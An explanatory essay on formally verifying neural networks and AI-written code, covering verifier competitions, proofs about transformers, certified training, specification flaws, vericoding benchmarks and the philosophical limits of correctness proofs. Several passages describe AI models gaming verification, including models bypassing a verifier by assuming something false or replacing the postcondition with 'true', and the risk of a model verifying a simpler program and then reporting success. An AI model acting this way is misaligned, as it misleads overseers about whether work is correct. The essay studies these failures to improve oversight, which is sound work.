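The number of teams submitting verifiers to the competition also rose from eight to eleven in a year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Verifiers still make mistakes. On the main set of problems, α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 correct answers and one wrong one, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong ones.

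### Proofs about transformers

The two vision transformers in the competition are far smaller than a modern chatbot. They have two or three layers and label only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. The organisers of this set had replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to analyse. They had also removed the easy problems, so 123 proofs out of 200 is a better result than it looks.

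A verifier called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 problems. But the organisers had filtered out nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so this set is unlikely to reveal whether a verifier accepts false properties. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so its perfect score here is weak evidence that its proofs are correct.

Another set of 1,080 problems concerns language, with sentences that include questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. For each problem, software produces several rewordings of a sentence, and a language model turns each version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier takes the smallest box that contains all the lists and tries to prove that a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in it. Two verifiers decided all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

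A chatbot could use such a classifier to tell when it must disclose that it is an AI. But the proof covers only the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and not the language model that produces the numbers. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. A counterexample may also be harmless, because a point inside the box need not correspond to any real sentence.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether small changes to GPT-2's internal representation of a text could change the next token it predicts. GPT-2 is a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified that the token would stay the same in 40% of 50 samples. The method relies on a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54%, but some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 produced no wrong certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller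 model. Because this evidence comes from testing, the certificates are not full proofs.

*BlockCert* (2025) combines a theorem checked in Lean with measurements on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The aim is to replace parts of the model, called blocks, with versions that are easier to understand, and to limit the total error. A standard bound of this kind is

total error ≤ ε₁ · L₂ · L₃ · … · Lₙ + ε₂ · L₃ · … · Lₙ + … + εₙ,

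where εᵢ is the largest error that replacing block i can introduce, and Lᵢ is the largest factor by which block i can enlarge a difference in its input. The theorem is certain, but the numbers that go into it are not. The errors come from a set of test prompts, and the researchers assume the limits on the factors because they can't prove useful ones for every input. They explicitly do not claim a formal guarantee for all inputs. The formula also shows why deep networks are difficult. If each of 20 later blocks could double a difference, an error in the first block could grow a million times.

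A firm result is easier to get for a single prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that bounds the probability that a model's answer has some property, such as containing no harmful text. The verifier follows the most likely answers token by token and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the complete answers it has found so far have a total probability of 0.80 of satisfying the property and 0.05 of violating it. The other 0.15 belongs to answers it hasn't finished exploring, so the true probability of satisfying the property lies between 0.80 and 0.95. Further exploration narrows the range. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also aims to bound the probability of harmful answers, because existing verification methods do not readily apply to large language models.

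These bounds are useful to a developer who worries about a particular prompt, but they don't cover any other.

### Proofs built on an explanation of the network

A proof could be much shorter if it used knowledge of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and name the largest. They then set out to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, which is broader in scope than local robustness.

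The models use a simple method. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each token in the input gets. In these models, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The model then copies whatever it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest number.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program, given any weights, returns a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on the actual weights, which gives the bound. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof mainly by how much calculation the program needs.

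| Proof | Basic calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation and bound the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also bound the attention calculation more cheaply | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof uses the fact that a model of this design mixes the contributions of its inputs. If the model is right about certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the sequences that combine them. This proof needs about four million times less calculation than running the model on every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

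Even shorter proofs give much weaker bounds, because the explanation isn't exact. The weights contain small irregularities that aren't part of the simple method, and the proof must assume that these combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the bound on the combined effect of the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real effect, which made the proof worthless. The interval bounds for y failed for the same reason. Some of this weakness is avoidable. Splitting one term into its average and a remainder before assuming the worst case raised the third proof's bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

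Researchers have since applied the method to other small networks, and they now value it partly as a test of explanations of how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. An explanation that leads to a worthless bound has probably missed something.

The LessWrong practitioner who doubts that proofs about toy transformers can practically be scaled up regards the 2024 paper as approximately a negative result. That seems right, mainly because the shortcut in the second proof doesn't carry over to larger networks. Gross and colleagues establish it for transformers with a single layer of attention and nothing else. They suspect that many larger networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour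 instead of worst-case proofs. Vocabulary size is a smaller obstacle. The calculation in the second proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary and the square of the input length, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs of 100 tokens would require about 10¹⁹ steps, far fewer than training a large language model takes.

### How the arithmetic changes the difficulty

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for real-number networks with ReLU units, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

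One set of networks in the 2026 competition shows where the difficulty comes from. It encodes logic puzzles whose clauses look like "a or not b or c", where each letter stands for 1 (true) or 0 (false). The solver has to find values that make every clause true. One way to test this clause is with the unit

ReLU(b − a − c),

which outputs 1 if the clause is false, when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and outputs 0 for all other combinations. Adding up such units counts the false clauses. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each letter x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Proving that the count and these penalties are never all zero is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

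Exact arithmetic doesn't remove this difficulty, because at the inputs that could solve the puzzle, every value in the network is already a small whole number, which any common format can represent without rounding. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many puzzles are easier. The competition included 100 puzzles with up to 100 letters each, and four verifiers solved all of them.

Rounding can make the problem harder. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying a network exactly as it runs on integers of limited width is PSPACE-hard if the property can be any formula about the bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, most experts believe, much harder problems.

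This result can't apply to a fixed width such as 8 bits unless NP equals PSPACE. With 8-bit numbers, anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, so the problem is in NP. The extra difficulty arises when the width is part of the input and can become enormous. For everyday formats, rounding causes a more practical difficulty. Between two corners, the graph of a ReLU network computed in real numbers is a straight line, and linear relaxation depends on this. Rounding turns the line into a staircase with a huge number of steps, which is one reason the software verifiers in the previous section struggled with complete networks.

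Finite arithmetic can make an unsolvable problem about transformers solvable. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied transformer encoders that read a whole text and either accept or reject it. They asked whether there is a text, of any length, that a given encoder accepts. For the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, this problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Encoders with fixed-width numbers can't make such fine distinctions in their attention, and for them the problem is decidable. It is still NEXPTIME-hard in some cases, so any general method must take exponential time on some inputs.

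Real language models accept a limited number of tokens and use numbers of limited width, so in principle someone could check every prompt. Undecidability therefore doesn't rule out proving properties of these models. Verified arithmetic supports this argument by establishing that the numbers behave as their format requires, but it doesn't reduce the 10⁵⁰⁰ cases to check.

### Building networks that are easier to verify

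One reply is that engineers can choose a network's design and training method with the proof in mind, just as they design bridges whose strength they can calculate.

The reply has some merit, because how hard a network is to verify depends on how it represents a function, not only on the function. A program called Relusplitter, which its developers used to make problems for the 2026 competition, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. If engineers can make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes, it is reasonable to hope they can also make one easier to verify.

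Certified training makes a network's robustness easier to prove. It lowers both the loss on the training examples and an upper bound, computed with a method such as interval arithmetic, on the loss within a small region around each example. This pushes the network towards weights for which the bounds are tight. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way, using 10,000 test images per network and allowing the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. Changes to the images are expressed as fractions of the full range of a colour value.

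| Images and permitted change | Network | Labelled correctly | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Proving the property for two thirds of the test images is an achievement, because each proof covers far too many altered images to check one by one. But accuracy is far below the 99% that ordinary, much larger networks reach on CIFAR-10. It falls to 57% when the permitted change rises from 2/255 to 8/255, which is still hard for a person to notice. Widening the network used for the 2/255 change improved its accuracy on unaltered images, but reduced the share of images with a proof and more than doubled the number of undecided cases.

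This approach suits small controllers better. In one set of competition problems, the controller steers a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. Researchers trained it together with a second network that computes a quantity similar to energy. If this quantity falls at every step, the drone settles into a stable position, so the verifier only has to prove that it falls throughout a region. The two best verifiers decided all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while the next best decided nine. To make this possible, the designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. The proofs therefore establish stability, which matters far more to a pilot than an unchanged label, but only for the approximated motion.

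Nobody has shown that a general-purpose language model can be trained to be verifiable in this sense. If certified training reduces accuracy this much on small photographs, there is little reason to expect only a small reduction for a model that must handle any text. A more promising design leaves the large model unverified and passes its output through a small component that engineers can verify. In the medical example, a few lines of code could reject any recommended dose above a fixed maximum. Like the clamp on the brake pressure, this limit would hold for any weights, but it wouldn't ensure that the patient needed the medicine.

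## Comparing the specification with what people want

Proving that a program stays within a dose limit is easy, but a program that never recommends any medicine also stays within it. The proof checker won't flag this, because it compares the program only with its specification.

Sorting a list is the classic example. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j.

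For the input [3, 1, 3], the right answer is [1, 3, 3]. But a routine that always returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. If the engineer adds that the output must be as long as the input, [0, 0, 0] still passes. If the output must also contain every value in the input and no others, [1, 1, 3] still passes. If each value must also occur as often in the output as in the input, only [1, 3, 3] passes.

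The minimum distance that Seshia and colleagues suggest for a moving car has the same weakness, because a car that never moves always satisfies it. If the engineers also require the car to reach its destination within an hour, a blocked road can make the specification impossible to meet. If they let the car stop and call for help instead, it can satisfy every requirement by calling for help without leaving its garage.

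### Missing, weak, vacuous and mistranslated requirements

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give exact definitions of some of these failures for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A specification there has a precondition P, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition Q, which relates the input to the output. The permitted outputs for an input x are

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}.

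A specification is strong if A(x) contains exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if A(x) contains more than one output for some permitted input. It is infeasible if A(x) is empty for some permitted input, and vacuous if no input satisfies P.

A weak specification can be appropriate, as when a route planner has several good routes to choose from. The strong specification "sort the list in descending order" permits exactly one output, but it is wrong for someone who wants ascending order. It therefore helps to classify failures by how the formula came to differ from what the person wanted.

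| Failure | Example for a sorting routine | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No rule against changing the original list | The program does something unwanted that no requirement mentions |
| Too weak | The output must be in order | A wrong program passes |
| Vacuous | The input must have more than ten items and fewer than five | Every program passes |
| Mistranslated | The output must be in descending order | A correct program fails, or known examples disagree with the formula |

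Real verified systems have had incomplete specifications. Silva and colleagues describe one for IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. IronFleet's code made sure that a request sent twice would run only once, but the specification didn't require this. Other researchers disabled the protection with a small patch, and the program still passed verification.

Sometimes almost the whole specification is missing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model writes Dafny code. On a standard set of 164 small programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked that they would finish and were well formed, but not that their answers were right. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single "verified" percentage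 more than the method, which was not meant to prove a general postcondition.

One program in the collection that Silva and colleagues studied has a postcondition that is too weak. The program should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but the postcondition requires only that the number not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

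Mistranslation is harder to spot because the formula can look complete. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One routine belonged to FrodoKEM, an encryption method that comes in several sizes. The agent's specification stored two bits in each number, which is right only for the smallest size. Every proof succeeded, and the smallest size passed its tests. Only published examples of correct output for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

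### What a robustness specification leaves out

Local robustness doesn't require the original label to be right, so a network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust. Ladner and colleagues avoid this problem in their tables by counting only images that the network labels correctly, which they can do because people had already labelled the test images. The same check isn't possible for images that a car's camera has yet to record, because nobody has labelled them.

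The specification's measure of distance between images also doesn't match what matters to people. If a camera image shifts sideways by one pixel, a person sees the same street. But where black borders white, the shift can change a colour value from 0 to 255, far more than the change of 8 that the specification allows. Engineers can write a separate specification for shifts, and others for rain, glare and dirt on the lens, but they have to think of each one.

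A small change to an input can also change its correct label. Suppose a diseased medical scan differs from a healthy one only by a faint shadow, which changes no pixel by more than 10. Suppose also that the specification requires robustness around both scans, so the network must keep its label for each when pixels change by up to 8. The image halfway between the scans differs from each by at most 5 per pixel. A network that labelled both scans correctly and was robust around both would have to label this image both "healthy" and "diseased", which is impossible. The same conflict arises whenever two inputs that need different labels are no more than 2ε apart, where ε is the permitted change.

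Adding a single character to a text can change "5 mg" to "50 mg". A specification for a medical chatbot therefore has to distinguish changes that should affect the answer from those that shouldn't, and this distinction is much of what the chatbot itself has to learn.

### Why honesty and harmlessness are hard to specify

Most developers want a language model to be honest and harmless, but neither word has an accepted formal definition.

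An honest model can't be defined as one that produces only true sentences. Someone who repeats an error from a textbook says something false but is still honest. A seller who praises a car's new engine and doesn't mention that the brakes have failed may say only true things, but deceives the buyer. Proving that a model meets this definition would also require a formal test of truth for every sentence about history, medicine or the user's own life.

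Defining an honest model as one that asserts only what it believes is closer to ordinary usage. But proving that a model meets this definition would require expressing "the model believes this" as a formula about the network's weights and internal values, and researchers have not agreed on one. The seller's deception also depends on what the buyer will conclude when the seller doesn't mention the brakes, so the specification would have to describe the buyer too.

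Harm depends even more on facts outside the text. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a painkiller, but the same answer may endanger someone in despair. If both type the same question, a specification based only on the conversation has to permit the same answers for both. A definition of harm also has to state what an answer is compared with, since a refusal can harm a patient who has nobody else to ask. People disagree about such cases, so anyone who writes a formal definition has to take a side. A specification that refers to physical injury also needs a mathematical description of the world beyond the computer.

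A model that never answers poses the same problem as the car that never moves. It meets many simple definitions of honesty and harmlessness because it produces no lies or dangerous advice.

Engineers can replace "harmless" with a measurable condition, for instance that a second network gives each answer a harm score below 0.01. A tool that bounds the probability of harmful text needs a test like this to decide which texts count as harmful. But the proof is then about the score, and it remains valid even if the second network gives a harmful answer a low score.

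Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is more hopeful and sees no principled reason why a rich enough formal language couldn't express values, or even love. That may be so, but Miranda doesn't define either. Knowing that a value can be expressed in principle also doesn't help an engineer choose between competing formulas today.

Narrower rules are more practical. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an AI agent's proposed actions, such as sending a message or changing a file, against a policy that people have reviewed. A company could write an exact rule against sending customer records to outside addresses. The guarantee is that actions comply with the formal policy, assuming the inputs the system trusts are correct, and it covers only one kind of harm.

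### How optimisation finds the gaps

A careful programmer given the weak sorting specification will probably write a proper sorting routine anyway, because they know what sorting is for. But a computer search for the fastest program that meets the specification will find one that always returns the empty list.

A simple calculation shows how the strength of the search matters. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the programs that meet a specification exploits a gap in it. Someone who picks one of these programs at random has a 0.01% chance of getting a bad one. Now suppose a search tries 100,000 of them and keeps the fastest, and that exploiting the gap makes a program faster than any honest solution. The chance of ending up with a bad program is

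1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

The specification and the share of bad programs are the same in both cases. The gap between the specification and what people want is now almost certain to matter only because the search is thorough and rewards programs that exploit that gap.

Training a network is also a search. If engineers rewarded a classifier only for keeping its label the same when an image changes slightly, it could get a perfect score by giving every image the same label. Certified training avoids this by rewarding correct labels too. For a goal such as harmlessness, where the full list of requirements is unknown, a more powerful search has more chances to find a solution that meets the stated requirements but violates one the engineers left out.

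### Moving the work into verified code

One way around these problems is to have the network write ordinary programs, rather than trying to specify what the network itself does. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that powerful networks should learn new knowledge and algorithms, then export them as formally verified code, which people would deploy instead of the network. He calls this vericoding. A person writes the specification, an AI system writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms the proof. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of what they have learned.

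Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested the middle step in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). They collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. Some came from existing collections, and language models translated many of the specifications from plain English or from one formal language to another. In a typical task, the program must add two numbers, each represented as a list of binary digits. The specification requires the value of the output list to equal the sum of the values of the input lists.

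Each model received a specification with gaps where the program and proof should go. If the verifier rejected an attempt, the model received the error messages and could try again, usually for up to five attempts in total. The main experiments tested nine models.

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust (Verus) | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

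Tegmark's talk quotes the percentages in the middle column, which overstate what a user of any one model could have expected. They also don't show that one language is better than another, because the task sets differed and the models' training data contained far more mathematics than program verification in Lean.

Progress since then has been fast. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) repeated the test on 423 of the Lean tasks, leaving out groups whose specifications came from machine translation of informal text or partly from code scraped off the internet. With the original procedure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%. It solved 95.0% when it could reason before answering, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's library, with up to 50 calls to the model per task. The paper concludes that recent models have effectively exhausted the benchmark. Most of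 these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, so the result doesn't show that models can verify a large system. But it suggests that finding a proof will often be easier than checking that the specification matches what people want.

The quality of the specifications has not kept up. In a random sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones. Where a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions, as the argument about optimisation predicts. The researchers also had to stop the models from bypassing the verifier, for example by assuming something false or replacing the postcondition with "true".

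Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, welcomes verified software but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that explicit programs won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep deploying neural networks for them. He also thinks a system that is only a tool won't stay one for long, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and automatically carrying out the answer.

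His objection about performance is the more serious one for Tegmark's plan. The benchmark measures how well models write programs for specifications that already exist. It doesn't test whether a network can export a skill such as recognising a pedestrian, for which nobody has a specification. Tegmark's conjecture might still be right, but success at adding binary numbers is little evidence for it. Vericoding already looks promising for a message parser or a payment system, where people can state what they want. Tegmark says his group is working on verifying the messaging app Signal.

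Hatfield-Dodds also objects to proofs about the networks. He thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle, and says that a proof that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers will be irrelevant. The proofs about image classifiers show that he overstates the second point, since rounding doesn't change a network's label when its margin is large enough. For language models, though, the evidence so far mostly supports him.

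### When models write the specifications

If people find specifications hard to write, AI models might write them. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 189 programming tasks in Lean. A model reads a description in English and has to produce the program, the specification and the proof, and the researchers score each one separately.

"VERINA: Benchmarking Verifiable Code Generation" scores specifications by combining proof attempts with tests. One task is to remove the item at a given position from a list. Counting from zero, removing item 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. A good specification accepts this output and rejects altered versions such as [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4]. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the tasks and good specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs in one try.

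*CLEVER* (2025) sets a stricter test with 161 problems. The model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to one that a person wrote, then write a program and prove that the program meets the person's specification. The human specifications avoid formulas that a computer could run, because a model could copy such a formula as its program. At first, no method completed more than one problem.

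*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three newer AI agents on the same problems. The best completed 59. But the agents also reported faults in the human-written specifications, and the audit concluded that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted all of them.

Many of the faults were mistakes in writing the logic. In 15 problems, the specification used "P and Q" where it should have used "if P, then Q". For example, a program may be required to return 0 if its input list is empty. Written with "and", the specification requires the list to be empty and the result to be 0, which no program can satisfy for a non-empty list. In 21 others, the writer had misunderstood the English description. A further 13 problems had sound specifications but ambiguous descriptions, so an agent could choose a reasonable reading and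 still fail the equivalence test.

Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent may not show that they describe the same behavior. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if any program that meets one for all inputs also meets the other for all inputs, and vice versa. If no program can meet either, they count as equivalent however much they differ. The auditors found two proofs that held for this reason.

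The agents' success at spotting errors is encouraging, but trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For most of the rest, the agents wrote programs that were proved to meet the flawed specification.

Other tests show that models still leave out requirements. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. It required only that the two numbers not both be even, which lets through 3 and 6. On another problem, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated specification that rejected correct answers. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found that the model Kimi K2.7 Code produced verified Rust programs as often with its own specifications as with reference ones, even though its own covered substantially fewer of the requirements.

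Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always links the proof to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. A faulty test or compiler could explain some of these failures, but the most likely cause is specifications that don't correctly describe what the programs were meant to do.

### Policies translated into logic

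Some commercial services apply the same idea to a chatbot's answers. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers Automated Reasoning checks, which compare answers with a customer's written policy. The checks are meant to help steer a model towards text that is "provably consistent with your policy". The service translates the policy into logical rules and the answer into values for the same variables, then uses formal logic to check whether the values agree with the rules. According to *VERAFI* (2025), language models do the translation into logic.

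Suppose a company grants parental leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months of service. The rule might become

if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave.

This rule slightly mistranslates "at least 12", which should be ≥ 12, so it doesn't establish that an employee with exactly 12 months is entitled to leave. The answer has to be translated too. If an employee worked for eight months, left for a year and came back for six, the translator has to set tenureMonths to 14 or 6, and the policy may not specify which. The logical step that follows can be valid with either value.

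AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the plain-English description of each variable the most important factor in translation accuracy. The guide also warns against writing the bare statement "eligibleForParentalLeave" as a rule, because this makes every employee eligible. Such an error could be hard to find in a long policy.

AWS, which sells the service, claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). If this is the share of correct answers that the service approves, a service that approved everything would score 100%, so customers also need to know how many wrong answers it approves. AWS recommends testing policies with sample questions, and its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of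 the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

Such a service can still be very useful. The rules are explicit, so a lawyer or manager can inspect them, and a failed check can show which rule an answer broke. But nobody has proved that either translation is correct, so "provably" applies only to the step between them.

### Reviewing a specification instead of a program

Supporters of formal methods have a good reply to all this. Someone has to check something, and a short specification is easier to check than a large program. Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof runs to hundreds of pages but whose statement fits on one line:

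no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n > 2.

If Lean accepts the proof, a person only has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Miranda sees this as a way for people to oversee AI systems that produce arguments faster than anyone can read them, but concedes that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all".

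The reply works best where the statement is short and its words already have agreed meanings, as in number theory. It works less well for programs. In VERINA, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program 9, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program only 38. A reviewer also has to read the definitions that the specification uses, since a mistake in the definition of "sorted" can make a theorem trivial even though it looks correct. If the proof also has to cover the compiler, the chip or a reactor's temperature, the statement must describe them too, which gives the reviewer more to read.

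CLEVER is the most worrying evidence, because half of its specifications were faulty even though they concern small, familiar tasks. But the auditors could identify each fault precisely, which is much harder with a vague English requirement. People can also reuse a reviewed specification across many versions of the program. On balance, the reply justifies writing specifications wherever people can state what they want, but it doesn't help with harmlessness, for which there is no short statement to review.

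Another risk when AI systems write everything is that a model may find a program too complicated to verify, verify a simpler program of its own instead, and report success. The reviewer should therefore check that the theorem refers to the program that will run, and should write or at least approve the theorem's statement before the model starts on the proof.

### Testing a specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that only the user can finally decide whether a specification is right. Several low-effort tests can make that decision easier.

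One check is whether the specification can be satisfied. The engineer finds at least one realistic input that meets the precondition and a program that meets the postcondition for that input. Another test catches contradictory assumptions. *KaPilot* (2026), a tool that writes specifications for Rust, adds the postcondition "false" and runs the verifier again. No result can satisfy "false", so verification should fail. If it still succeeds, the specification is vacuous. A failed proof can also reveal a faulty specification. In *KVerus* (2026), attempts to verify part of an existing system kept failing until a human expert noticed that the specification lacked two necessary conditions.

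A second test uses deliberately wrong programs. For a sorting routine, the engineer can try one that returns an empty list, one that drops duplicates and one that returns the input unchanged. If any of them passes verification, the specification is missing a requirement. Silva and colleagues automate this by making small changes to a correct program, keeping the changed versions that still pass, and comparing their outputs with the original's on inputs generated by Hypothesis. If the outputs differ, the specification permits more than one answer.

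They can also prove that a specification permits only one answer. Their tool asks Dafny to establish

if Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′), then y = y′

for every permitted input x. Out of 3,910 specifications, the tool settled 91% automatically one way or the other. The results contradicted the labels in existing collections for 16% of them. Even people had been too generous: of 20 wrong labels in a collection that people had labelled by hand, 19 called a weak specification strong.

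The same approach works without a program. Lahiri describes checking a specification against examples of correct output and then against altered versions of them. One specification, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, required every item in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Experts had rated it strong, even though an empty list would always satisfy it, because it didn't require the common elements to appear. The altered examples revealed this flaw, and replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed it.

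The third test is to have two people independently write specifications from the same description, then try to prove them equivalent. A failed proof often uncovers an ambiguity. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which could mean [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. A tool called TiCoder looks for inputs for which different readings give different outputs, and has the user choose the right one. In a small study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

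Restating a formula in plain language can also help. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, did this for access policies, the rules for who may use what in a cloud system. Language models explained these policies fluently but not precisely enough, so their tool calculates which requests a policy allows and rejects any simplified description that differs too much from the result. On the hardest task in their user study, accuracy in reviewing policy changes rose from 39% to 93%.

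These tests also apply to claims about AI systems. A buyer told that a classifier is provably robust can ask whether a network that gives every image the same label would pass. If a supplier says a chatbot is provably harmless, the buyer can ask whether a chatbot that never answers would meet the specification, and can ask for an example of a harmful answer that the specification would rule out.

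## Extending a proof to the physical world

A useful specification for a car's software has to cover brakes, roads and obstacles, because people judge a car by whether it hits anything. Proving that the software meets this specification requires a world model, a mathematical description of the environment and how it responds to the system's outputs. The proof is about this description rather than the real road. Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about this difference long before anyone tried to verify a neural network.

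### A false alarm in 1960

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had actually detected its own radar signals reflecting off the rising moon.

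Smith (1985) concludes in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Programmers write a program and its specification in terms of the same simplified model of the world. A proof compares the program with the specification but doesn't compare the model with the world, so Smith wants to call the result "relative consistency". The designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, so any specification they wrote would probably have left it out, and the program could have met that specification perfectly.

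His more ordinary examples include some traffic lights that detect cars by their metal but miss bicycles, which contain too little iron to trigger them. A refrigerator specified to keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees will fail to do so if a customer unplugs it or runs a toaster inside it. To exclude such cases, the manufacturer would have to specify proper use, which means describing the customer as well as the machine.

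A simulation can't test whether the model fits the world, because the simulator runs on a model too. Smith therefore puts more trust in a record of reliable use and treats proof as "at best added insurance". Nobody can collect such a record for a system meant to fight a nuclear war, so he suggests slowing the weapons down to leave people time to think.

Part of Smith's argument is out of date. The largest verified programs in 1985 had a few hundred lines, and engineers have since verified an entire operating system kernel, seL4. But verifying a larger program would not add the moon to a model that omitted it. Smith also accepts that some environments, such as warehouse inventories and flight paths near an airport, are much easier to model than others, such as negotiations between people.

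### Fetzer's objection and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argues that an algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it, but a running program is a physical cause operating in a machine. Since knowledge of physical causes comes from experience and is never certain, he concludes that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

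Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field had ever promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had promised one when he wrote that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be deduced from its text.

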